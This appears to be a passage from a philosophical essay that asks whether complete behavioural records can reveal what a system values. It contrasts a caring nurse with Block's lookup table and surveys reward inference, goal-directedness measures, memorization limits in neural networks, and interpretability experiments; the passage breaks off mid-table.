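Even situations that seem to change what Nora wants don't settle what she values. The record includes what she would do if someone gave her a drug that made her cold to her patients. We can interpret the drug as giving her new values or as forcing her to act against what she has always wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which a machine manipulates or coerces a person, and both kinds of interpretation fit the person's policy.

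### Why the simplest explanation does not win

The reversed and routine explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer a simple theory to a contrived one that fits the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for Nora's policy is a million bits long. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The routine explanation consists of the million-bit program and a reward function that is always zero, which adds a handful of bits, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation is the kind explanation with two minus signs added,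 one for the rewards and one for the planner, so the two are about equally simple.

The routine explanation is short because a fixed routine for Nora's whole life doesn't have to be written as the enormous table. The shortest program for her policy might instead work out what would be good for the man each time he writes. Under the routine explanation, that entire program is a planner and there is no reward. Simplicity can help us choose the program, but it can't help us decide which part of it, if any, should be called "what Nora wants".

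Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the contrived ones. It has to separate wants from mistakes in every situation, and the policy doesn't contain that information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to say how much of each bid was error. If Nora sits with a patient until she is too tired to drive home safely, someone has to decide whether that is devotion or bad planning. These judgments differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their own after hearing an argument.

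The result depends on the programming language, because the length of a program does, and one could invent a language in which the kind explanation is the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They find that counting running time as well as length does not rule out contrived explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help much either, because a contrived explanation can use the routine explanation for some situations and, for the rest, a reward for doing whatever Nora does.

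The ambiguity would matter to a machine that had to act on Nora's behalf. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most any policy could earn under the same reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Without information about how rational Nora is, the machine cannot rule out that reward function.

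People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which they cannot learn from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot deduce how things ought to be from how they are. One such assumption might be that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This rules out the reversed explanation, because under the reversed rewards Nora does as badly as possible every time.

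But assuming competence does not rule out the routine explanation. If every action has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, and Nora makes no mistakes. To rule the explanation out, an observer must also assume that Nora wants something. That is reasonable to assume about a retired nurse who is built like the observer, but assuming it about the caring table would assume the answer, since the routine explanation is a nearly literal description of how the table works.

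### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think it is a mistake to look for a hidden fact behind the record. On their view, Nora wants the man to be safe if that is part of the best interpretation of everything she does. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he thinks is justified when it helps predict what the thing will do. Davidson argued that an interpreter must charitably assume that the person she is interpreting is mostly consistent and right. A charitable interpreter would never arrive at the reversed explanation.

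Interpretationists can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because they never claimed that the record alone determines an interpretation. They also rely on standards for a good interpretation, which come from the practice of interpreting people. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) says that people ordinarily converse for reasons, and that they ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may be able to tell them. If a stranger typed "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?", the man would naturally suppose that she wanted to know and thought he might answer. By the same standards, someone who reads the question in the table's record will find a want and a belief behind it.

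Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretationism and its main rival, representationalism, to language models. Representationalism looks for inner states that stand for things in the world. They find that models' behavior in games suggests goals but does not settle whether the models have them. The lookup table behaves more consistently than a model does, so on a purely interpretationist test it would be a better candidate for having desires.

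Interpretationists cannot use the table's stupidity to argue that it has no values. Lederman and Mahowald emphasize that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and does not require them to be conscious or intelligent. Someone could therefore agree with Block that the table has the intelligence of a toaster and still hold that it wants the man to be safe.

People who think a complete record of behavior settles what a system values have to choose between accepting that the table cares and adding a condition about how it produces its behavior. Accepting that it cares is consistent and explains why we can know that other people care without examining their brains, but it has strange consequences. The table that formed by accident on a blank tape would care about the man as much as Nora does. The mixed machine would care about him too, although its knowledge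 that he is in danger has no influence on what it writes to him. And if a programmer deleted the entry for his first message, the best interpretation of the remaining behavior would presumably be that a caring machine had made one terrible slip.

An interpretationist could instead require that a system with desires work out its responses from representations of the people it deals with, or at least not retrieve those responses from storage. She could then deny that the lookup table cares. But she would also be accepting psychologism about caring, the view that two systems with the same complete record of behavior can differ in what they want because of what happens inside them.

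She might try to avoid this conclusion by counting more things as behavior. If the record included what each system would do after surgery, their records would differ, because removing a memory from Nora would have different effects from removing an entry from the table. This is a sensible way to investigate a mind, but how a system responds to surgery depends on how its parts work together, so the longer record partly describes its processing.

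### Agents and devices

Dennett proposed that a system has goals to the extent that goals help to predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system. One treats it as a device and gives the output for each input, and the other treats it as an agent and gives its goal. They first assign the two descriptions equal probability, then update according to how well each predicts what the system does.

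Some of their examples are informal. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". They also consider one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network chooses good moves even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal, winning at Go, is easy to describe.

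One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device description treats the triangle as following a small lookup table, which assigns a move to each of 24 contexts, based on which of six kinds of cell the triangle faces and which of four directions it last moved in. The agent description treats it as heading for one of the balloons, usually by the shortest route. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was overwhelmingly favored. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was favored by odds of roughly 940 to 1. The agent description was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

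The method uses only the triangle's path. If somebody had stored the moves to the magenta balloon in advance and played them back, the odds would still have been 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. Likewise, a larger version of the method would give the same result for Nora and the caring table. This doesn't contradict Orseau and colleagues, who present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's assumptions and don't claim to detect a goal inside the system. They also note that the agent description can have only a limited advantage. With an ideal measure of simplicity that ignores running time, one can always turn a description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that interprets the first as the second. The program adds a fixed length, however long the record is, much as the routine explanation of Nora is never much longer than the kind one.

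### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that needs no rival device. They imagine agents that pursue a given goal with different degrees of competence, from acting at random to never making a mistake. The score is how much better the closest match among these agents predicts the system's behavior than random guessing does.

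Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the agent model that best predicts it also does so 80 percent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward getting the cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

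If the choice between asking the man and sending him the list works like the mouse's choice, with his safety as the cheese, the table and Nora both score 0.69. A nurse who always gave the more dangerous reply would also score 0.69, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. This would separate the kind nurse from the dangerous one, but it assumes that agents do better than chance at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

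The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals that concern outcomes in the world, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. Goals that are too easy earn low scores. When they enlarged the target area in a grid world with a cliff from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. By this standard, the goal that the man should get some reply explains very little about Nora, much less than the goal that he should be alive in the morning.

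*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) mainly objects that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal and the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether cream cheese would do. A complete record would answer some of these questions, since it would include what the mouse did when offered cream cheese, but it wouldn't answer all of them. Nora might want the man to be safe for his own sake, or she might want never to lose another patient, and she might act the same way in either case because she counts everyone she talks to as a patient.

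### Counting the size of the machine

A score can separate Nora from the table only if it depends on something besides their behavior. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses a score that also depends on the system's size, dividing the logarithm of the number of cases by the size in bits. For example, the four replies about bridges average about a hundred characters, or 800 bits, so the table holds about 3,200 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the table's score is 2 divided by 3,200, or about 0.0006.

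Multiplication gives a cleaner comparison, because a short set of rules can replace the table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* assigns 7 bits to each stored product and about 800 bits to the ordinary method of long multiplication, including the single-digit products it uses.

| System | Size in bits | Cases handled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stored replies about bridges | 3,200 | 4 | 0.0006 |
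| Stored products of single digits | 700 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Stored products of two-digit numbers | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| Long multiplication, two-digit numbers | 800 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, hundred-digit numbers | 800 | 10^200 | 0.83 |

The stored two-digit products and the rules for long multiplication give the same answers to 10,000 questions, but the rules score almost ninety times as high. (The paper prints 0.00005 for the larger table, which is roughly what a logarithm to base 10 would give.) The rules stay the same size as the numbers get longer, so their score keeps rising. The paper reserves the word "knowing" for systems like this. It excludes even an electronic circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit.

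The caring table does badly on this test, and Nora does well. Her brain is large, but the paper counts brains as knowing systems because a brain of fixed size can respond to a practically endless variety of situations. The nurse's practiced sentence would lower her score slightly because stored answers take up room. But stored answers save time, and the paper allows that a system can store many of them and still know its subject, as people who have memorized their multiplication tables do.

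The score does not measure caring, though. The paper separates the capacity to produce varied outputs from whether the outputs are correct, and the formula does not measure whether they are kind. A tormentor as resourceful as Nora would score as high as she does. The mixed machine's reasoning about medicines and schedules would raise its score, even though that reasoning has no effect on its kindness. At best, a low score is a reason to doubt that a system works out its kind responses, while a high score does not show what the system is working toward.

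More importantly, the score separates Nora from the table only because it measures the table entry by entry. The programmers derived those entries from a theory of Nora, which is a much shorter description of the same contents. If the formula used the length of that description, the table would score about as well as Nora. Their behavior is equally compressible, but Nora contains something like the short description, while the table contains the expanded version.

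Nora and the table have the same policy, so no measure that depends only on the policy can tell them apart, whether it is based on a simple goal, a good prediction or a short program. A measure that distinguishes them has to use facts about the mechanism. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* presents as a new prediction that two systems with identical outputs over a finite range of cases can fall into different classes, but Block claimed the same about intelligence in 1981. Anyone who adopts a score of this kind for caring accepts psychologism about caring.

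A behaviorist could judge by the policy alone and say that the table cares. She could also say that we describe systems as caring when it is convenient to do so, as Orseau and colleagues say of agents. Both replies are coherent. But someone who thinks there is a fact about whether Nora cares, and that the table doesn't care, can't determine that fact from the record of behavior.

### Reading values off the mechanism

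MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it might be better to reverse-engineer a network to find which outcomes it aims at, and they hope to apply their own score to a network's internal states. But looking inside a network still requires assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to recognize goal-directed networks from their internal activity. The researchers labeled the classifier's training examples on the theory that networks trained with sparse feedback are more goal-directed than networks trained with frequent feedback. A detector for caring would likewise need examples of systems that care, and somebody would have to choose them.

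Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what knowing the mechanism can add to a record of behavior. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her two kings give her a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he has that pair. She stays in the game. She may want his money, in which case her brain might run a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. Or she may be in love with him and want to lose so that he will feel good about himself, in which case the program might estimate her chance from Bob's behavior and stay in if it is below one half.

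Someone who could read Alice's program would know which of these she wanted, even though she makes the same move in both cases. But this is true only if the part labeled "chance of winning" actually tracks her chance of winning. Brains don't come with labels, and a programmer can label a machine misleadingly. Similarly, in the kind explanation of Nora, the 5 for asking the man measures concern for him only if something in Nora connects it to how he is doing.

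## How far trained neural networks resemble lookup tables

A record of behavior can't distinguish Nora from the caring table, so anyone who suspects that a language model is a kind of caring table has to ask how the model works. A language model is a neural network, which turns input into output through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, and large models have billions or trillions of them. Nobody enters replies into a network by hand, but training could still leave it with something like a list of them. The number of parameters limits how complete that list can be.

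### The size of a complete table

To calculate the number of possible hour-long conversations, Block started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, a number he called utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 such sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

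McDermott counts whatever the interrogator could type, because a complete table has to cope with nonsense too. He allows messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and estimates that there are about 10^367 of them. The observable universe has a volume of about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being roughly 10^-35 meters. So the entries for a single turn would not fit in the universe even if each took up only one cubic Planck length. A conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10^18,350 entries. (He prints 10^17,500, apparently through a slip, but nothing depends on the difference.)

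Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible lookup table could handle. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which comes to about 17 bits a second. Each extra second multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 100,000. A table that stored one bit in every cubic Planck length of the universe could handle 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, the table could handle 0.6 seconds more.

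A table that size would also be useless, because a reply stored a billion light-years away would take a billion years to arrive. Shieber therefore required that light could get from the edge of the machine to its center before the test ended, which cut the limit on the test's length to 27 seconds. Work on quantum gravity suggests that a region's surface area, rather than its volume, limits how much information it can hold, which lowers the figure to 18 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimeter could handle a test of 5.6 seconds. The man who asks about bridges needs about 4 seconds to speak his first message, so the test would end before the machine finished its reply. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds," which it says is too short to be a Turing Test.

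Block could accept all of this, since he was arguing against a definition. He even imagined a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the machine's tapes fit into a space the size of a human head. But the calculation does show that if people can build a machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up, or stays kind for an hour, it isn't running on a complete table.

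### What a network can store

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Most of these are gibberish, but at Shieber's rate of 5 bits a word, there are still 2^375, or about 10^113, likely English paragraphs of 75 words.

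Comparing these numbers with a network requires measuring how much the network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern, so a network can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying it took 704 bits, or 11 per token. The better a trained network predicted the strings, the fewer bits were needed to encode them, and Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved as bits stored. As they enlarged the set of strings, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,000 such strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

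Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the figure at 2 bits and predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for examples with random labels. The number seems to depend on the material and on how researchers build and train the network. Even the highest of these estimates is far too low for the complete table. At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, which would cover fewer than 10^13 of the 10^113 likely paragraphs even if each needed only one bit.

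Networks can't store all the text they learn from. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At their rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model has room for 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text. Ordinary text has many patterns, so a good compression program could shrink it considerably, but nowhere near 2,000-fold.

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text. Networks trained on little text stored individual passages. As the amount of text approached a network's capacity, its predictions of new text got worse, and once the text exceeded the capacity, they improved quickly. The researchers suggest that a network without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to general patterns. With enough text, the networks reproduced passages from their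 training hardly more often than passages they had never seen. However, the networks were small and the text had no repetitions. A sentence that occurs a million times on the web, such as a stock condolence, is much easier to store than one that occurs once.

Some things can't be shared in this way. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, separates facts, which a model must store one by one, from skills, which a better-trained model can pack into fewer parameters. A model can't work out by reasoning the year in which an obscure student contest began. Even if it can narrow the year to the last five centuries, it must still store about 9 bits to identify it. Li tested 93 models of known size on some 1,400 factual questions, from familiar to very obscure. Another language model generated about 400 of the questions, and most of the rest came from Wikidata, a public database of facts,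 and from records of researchers' publications. Scores rose steadily with each doubling of size, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On tests of reasoning, by contrast, small models have been catching up with larger ones. The study is a single-author preprint, and Li chose questions that are hard to answer by inference, so the results apply mainly to arbitrary facts.

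The telephone number of a crisis line is a fact of this kind, and a model has to store it or look it up. Noticing that the lost job changes the meaning of the question about bridges is more like a skill. A network might have one general way of noticing such things, which would take much less room than a list of cases. Storage limits make this likely, but they don't prove that any particular network works this way.

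### From programs to tables

A network that is too small to be a complete table could still be a compressed one, which reproduces many entries from fewer stored pieces. McDermott gives an example. Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name he might have given. A programmer can merge these branches, and shrink the table enormously, by adding one storage location for the name and one rule for using it. The machine then has a single state that stands for the interrogator's name and affects every later reply that depends on it. McDermott insists that Block's table be complete because a machine with enough such shortcuts is just an ordinary program.

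McDermott's main objection to Block relies on showing that a compiler could turn a program into Block's table. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha so accurately that it has whatever beliefs and thoughts she has (McDermott sets consciousness aside). The program keeps a store of facts, such as that her husband is called Herb. It reads a message, works out a reply using the store, updates the store and waits for the next message. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, and often works out some results in advance to make the program faster. Since there are finitely many possible messages, it could write a separate branch for each, work out the reply and the updated store for that branch, and then do the same for every possible next message. The result would be a list of instructions of the form "if the interrogator has typed this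 and then this, print that", which is Block's table. Every step preserves the program's behavior. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program's mental states would disappear, so he concludes that the table may be as intelligent as the program.

But many small steps can lead to something different, as a man who loses one hair at a time ends up bald. The compiler also does more than rearrange the program, because to fill in each branch it has to run the part that works out what Bertha would say. If that part thinks, it does so during the compiling, once for each branch, and only the results remain when the conversation starts. McDermott himself explains that once the branches contain every reply that Herb's name could affect, nothing needs the store of facts, and the compiler discards it. As with the caring table, anyone who wanted to change one fact would have to edit every branch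 it affects.

McDermott needs the compiler because he rules out tables written by people, which he thinks would only relay their writers' thoughts. He imagines a vast crowd of actors, each of whom prepares Bertha's reply to one possible message just before the interrogator types it. Nobody would say that the interrogator was talking to a machine. Then the actors prepare two messages ahead, then three, and finally the entire conversation. McDermott argues that no particular length of delay could turn a conversation with actors into one with a machine. However, the last version differs in more than its delay. In the earlier versions, the actors find out what the interrogator has typed and carry on from there, but in the last they never find out, just as the volunteers who wrote the caring table never learn that the man exists.

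Training works in the opposite direction from McDermott's compiler. It starts from an enormous number of examples and adjusts a network to fit them. The result could be anything from a store of those examples to a program that might have produced them. Addition simply illustrates the possibilities in between.

| How the system works | How it answers 36 + 59 | What it does with sums unlike those it was trained on |
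|---|---|---|
| Exact retrieval | It finds the stored answer, 95 | Nothing, or a guess |
| Approximate retrieval | If it has stored only 36 + 58, it returns 94 | It gives the answer to the most similar stored sum |
| Many narrow heuristics | It combines rules of thumb about size and final digits | It succeeds where the rules happen to apply |
| A general algorithm over representations | It adds the digits column by column and carries the 1 | It gets them right, as long as it has room to work |

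A single network can do all four in different circumstances. For example, it might retrieve the capital of France and use a general method to keep track of who is speaking.

### Inputs that a network cannot have stored

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models don't rely on retrieval alone, and that at least some of their behavior comes from processing representations. To avoid calling everything inside a network a representation, Yetman says that an internal state represents some feature if it meets four conditions:

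- The state carries information about the feature, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature.
- The system can use this information. Someone who can only mop up spilled milk with a map of Toronto can't use the information in it.
- Using the information enables robust behavior, meaning behavior that small changes in circumstances don't upset. The behavior needn't succeed, since a driver who always holds the map upside down gets lost quite reliably.
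- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behavior.

The information that Y carries about X is H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half the people who send a certain message are in danger. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any one of them is in danger. A state that is active for exactly the people in danger removes the whole bit, and a state that is active at random removes none of it.

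These conditions don't obviously exclude the complete caring table, whose replies stay sensible whatever the man says next. Yetman's argument is about the tables a real network could hold, which are incomplete. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12. So researchers can test a network on inputs it cannot have stored.

One such test uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Yetman describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, of the type that language models use, on millions of Othello games. They gave it only lists of moves, such as E6 and B3, with no rules or picture of the board. At its best, the network continued games with legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers then removed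 a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all the ways a game can go, and retrained the network on games from the rest. When they tested it on games from the whole tree, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. A list of the games it had seen would not have covered the missing quarter.

In another experiment that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick tested a language model on color names. They gave it 60 examples of numerical color codes with their names, such as 255, 165, 0 for orange, and asked it to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. Because the model might have memorized color charts during training, they also rotated the whole color space, which gave each code a different name but kept the colors in the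 same arrangement relative to one another. No ordinary chart contains those pairs, and the model still scored 36 percent. That is modest, though the scoring was strict and counted "wine" as wrong if the answer was "dark red". The model had learned something about how colors are arranged, but far less reliably than the Othello network had learned which moves are legal.

### Fuzzy tables

A defender of the table view can reply that these networks retrieve approximately. Walid Saba compares language models to fuzzy hash tables, which group similar inputs together and give them similar outputs, and Subbarao Kambhampati describes what the models do as approximate retrieval. A fuzzy table can return an answer for an input it has not stored. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that sorts English words by their pairs of adjacent letters. Its entry for "kitten" contains the pairs ki, it, tt,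 te and en and the French word "chaton". Three of the four pairs in the new word "kitty" match that entry, so the translator returns "chaton".

Yetman replies that a translator like this already uses representations, because it compares the input with stored features and works out its answer from the match. On this view, approximate retrieval is one way of processing representations, so it is no reason to deny that language models have them. Yetman says the same about the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, since compressing text may be how a network comes to have representations.

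This answers the charge that nothing inside the network stands for anything, but it also matters what the entries stand for. The same translator would give "chaton" for "mitten", which shares four of its five letter pairs with "kitten". Its entries represent spelling, and nothing in it represents cats. Similarly, a chatbot could send the man Nora's question because his message resembles others that people answered that way. It would have representations in Yetman's sense, but they might represent phrases about jobs and bridges rather than a man in danger. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent anything beyond text.

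### Altering one square

Good answers to new questions are evidence of representations, but Yetman denies that they are conclusive. Suppose Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven from work to the school. If she comes home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street in turn, or turned right whenever she could because she finds right turns more comfortable, and happened to reach the school. We can't tell which she did just from the fact that she got there.

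Researchers can learn more by examining a network's internal activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a probe, a small program, to predict the state of the board from the Othello network's internal activity. The probe accurately classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", so the activity carried that information. They then altered the activity to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

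One change inside the network had many effects, as a change to one of Nora's beliefs would and a change to one entry in the caring table would not. When Nanda and colleagues altered the network's record of one square, the moves that depended on that square also changed. Editing one entry in a list of stored games could not produce the same result.

Othello networks are small and specialized, but similar experiments work on ordinary language models. Yetman describes how Templeton and colleagues found patterns of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to particular subjects, including the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the bridge pattern to ten times its original strength, the model produced text about the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge.

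These experiments are about something closer to belief than to desire. Yetman says the four conditions apply to states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, and not to states that the world is supposed to fit, such as goals. The Othello network keeps track of the board, but these experiments don't show that it wants to win. Like the reasoning part of the mixed machine, a network could also have an accurate record of the man's danger and not use it to help him. To test for a desire, researchers would have to find and alter something that explains a wide range of kind replies, then check that all of them changed together.

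Probes can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that distinguished true statements from false ones by reading a language model's activity. The probes did well on the original statements, but when the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to below chance. The probes had probably detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original sets. A probe for danger could go wrong in the same way if it had learned to detect sad words. Yetman replies that even a probe like this detects some information, and that researchers can then test what the network does with it. But the man who photographs bridges and has just lost his job would also use sad words, so such a probe could wrongly flag him as in danger.

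### Shortcuts and small tables inside networks

A network that has representations in one part can still use shortcuts elsewhere, and researchers have found many. Near the end of an Othello game, almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network doesn't need to track the board, though it can. Nanda and colleagues found that at this stage it often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board.

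BERT, an earlier language model, relied on a cruder shortcut. Yetman reports that McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on whether one sentence followed from another, and found that it tended to answer yes if the first contained all the words of the second. By that rule, "the nurse called the doctor" implies "the doctor called the nurse". BERT did well on common tests because the rule usually works there, and failed on sentences where it doesn't.

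Yetman argues that whether a rule like BERT's enables robust behavior depends on the setting and on what one is trying to explain. If the question is how BERT does so well on the common tests, the rule is a good answer, and the states that carry it may count as representations. BERT's failures matter much more if the question is whether it understands sentences. Questions about caring are usually like this second question. People who ask whether a nurse cares about her patients want to know more than how she behaves on a typical shift, because an indifferent nurse can follow a good routine.

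Arithmetic shows how shortcuts can combine. Suppose a system adds 36 and 59 using two shortcuts. One estimates that the answer is between 91 and 100. The other looks up 6 and 9 in a table of the 100 possible pairs of final digits and finds that the answer ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. The system has no entry for 36 + 59 and never carries a 1, but its two parts together can replace a table with 10,000 entries. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that one of its models adds in much this way, with small lookup tables inside a larger mechanism. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the language models they studied did arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules, rather than by memorizing the sums or using one general method.

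Looking up 6 + 9 doesn't make a network like Block's machine. Most people also know the answer by heart and use it in longer sums. Yetman remarks that lookup tables are central to all sorts of complex systems, including computers and brains, and claims only that language models don't *always* rely on them. The network uses the stored digit in a further calculation, whereas the mixed machine's stored reply replaces everything the machine has worked out about the man. So if researchers found stored comforting phrases inside a language model, they would still need to know what selects a phrase and whether the model would drop it if it frightened somebody.

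Some of a model's behavior is probably just retrieval. Networks can memorize large sets of random data, and Yetman cites evidence that memorization is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in training. A common phrase like "I'm sorry for your loss" is therefore more likely to be plain retrieval than advice to a particular man about his sister, her house and the parrot he is looking after.

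### Hoel's argument from equivalent systems

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that today's language models are not conscious because they resemble simpler systems. He holds that a scientific theory of consciousness should be falsifiable and non-trivial. For any language model, there could be other systems with the same input/output function, and he argues that no theory that meets both requirements can judge those systems conscious. He thinks language models are too similar to those systems for such a theory to judge them conscious either.

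Scientists test theories of consciousness largely against what people say and do. This causes a problem when two systems behave identically but work differently, and the simplest example is a language model and a lookup table that gives the same replies. A theory based on internal workings may imply different conclusions about the two, although their replies provide no evidence of a difference. A theory based only on replies implies the same conclusion about both, but no reply could ever show that it is wrong. Hoel thinks that theories based on continual learning avoid this problem, and that current language models' failure to learn continually is closely connected with their lack of consciousness.

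Hoel's argument carries over most easily to emotional accounts of caring, because they require feeling. It has much less force against functional accounts, on which caring is a matter of what a state does. The caring table replies exactly as Nora does, so no test of their replies could support a theory on which she cares and it doesn't. But on a functional account, the claim that Nora wants the man to be safe is about what produces her replies. An experimenter could in principle test that claim as Nanda and colleagues tested the Othello network, by altering one state and seeing what else changed. It is much harder to say what alteration would show that a system was conscious.

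Matching a lookup table's outputs doesn't show that a trained network works like one. A program that adds column by column can agree with a stored list of sums up to some limit, but that doesn't mean the program has no method. Likewise, Block's programmers wrote a table that matches Aunt Bertha's side of a one-hour conversation. McDermott observes that any physical system would have the same conversation twice if someone could reset it to its earlier state, so repetition alone can't show that a system has no mind.

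Caring about someone probably doesn't require continual learning either. A nurse whose brain damage prevents her from forming lasting memories might still see that a patient is cold and look for a blanket because she wants him to be warm. She would forget him by the next day, which would limit what she could do for him, but her wish to help him that night would be real.

Learning matters more on the reward theory of desire, which holds that wanting the man's recovery means being organized so that signs of it would produce a learning signal. A model whose parameters stay fixed while it talks to him seems not to be organized this way. It can still adjust to what it reads during a conversation, as in the color experiment, where 60 examples were enough to change the names the model gave. But this is learning from reward only if some outcomes register inside the model as better than predicted,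 and a change in its answers doesn't show that they do.

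## Whether kind and safe behavior in language models is memorized, shallow or general

Evidence that networks represent things does not tell us how they come to act kindly, since a network can represent a game board accurately and still answer a desperate man with a stock phrase. Suppose a company trains a model on a thousand messages from people in distress, including the one about the lost job and the bridges, and pairs each with a reply that Nora would approve of. When the man writes, the model asks whether he is thinking of hurting himself.

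This reply is memorized if it depends on that one training example. It is shallow if it depends on a few surface cues, such as the words "lost my job" near the word "bridges". It is general if a single internal representation, perhaps of a person in danger, produces it and also produces fitting replies in situations unlike those in the training. The company could tell these apart by changing the message or by changing the model:

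| The reply is | A man who has been laid off asks about tall viaducts | A man who lost his job inspecting bridges asks for help with his résumé | Researchers weaken the state behind the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
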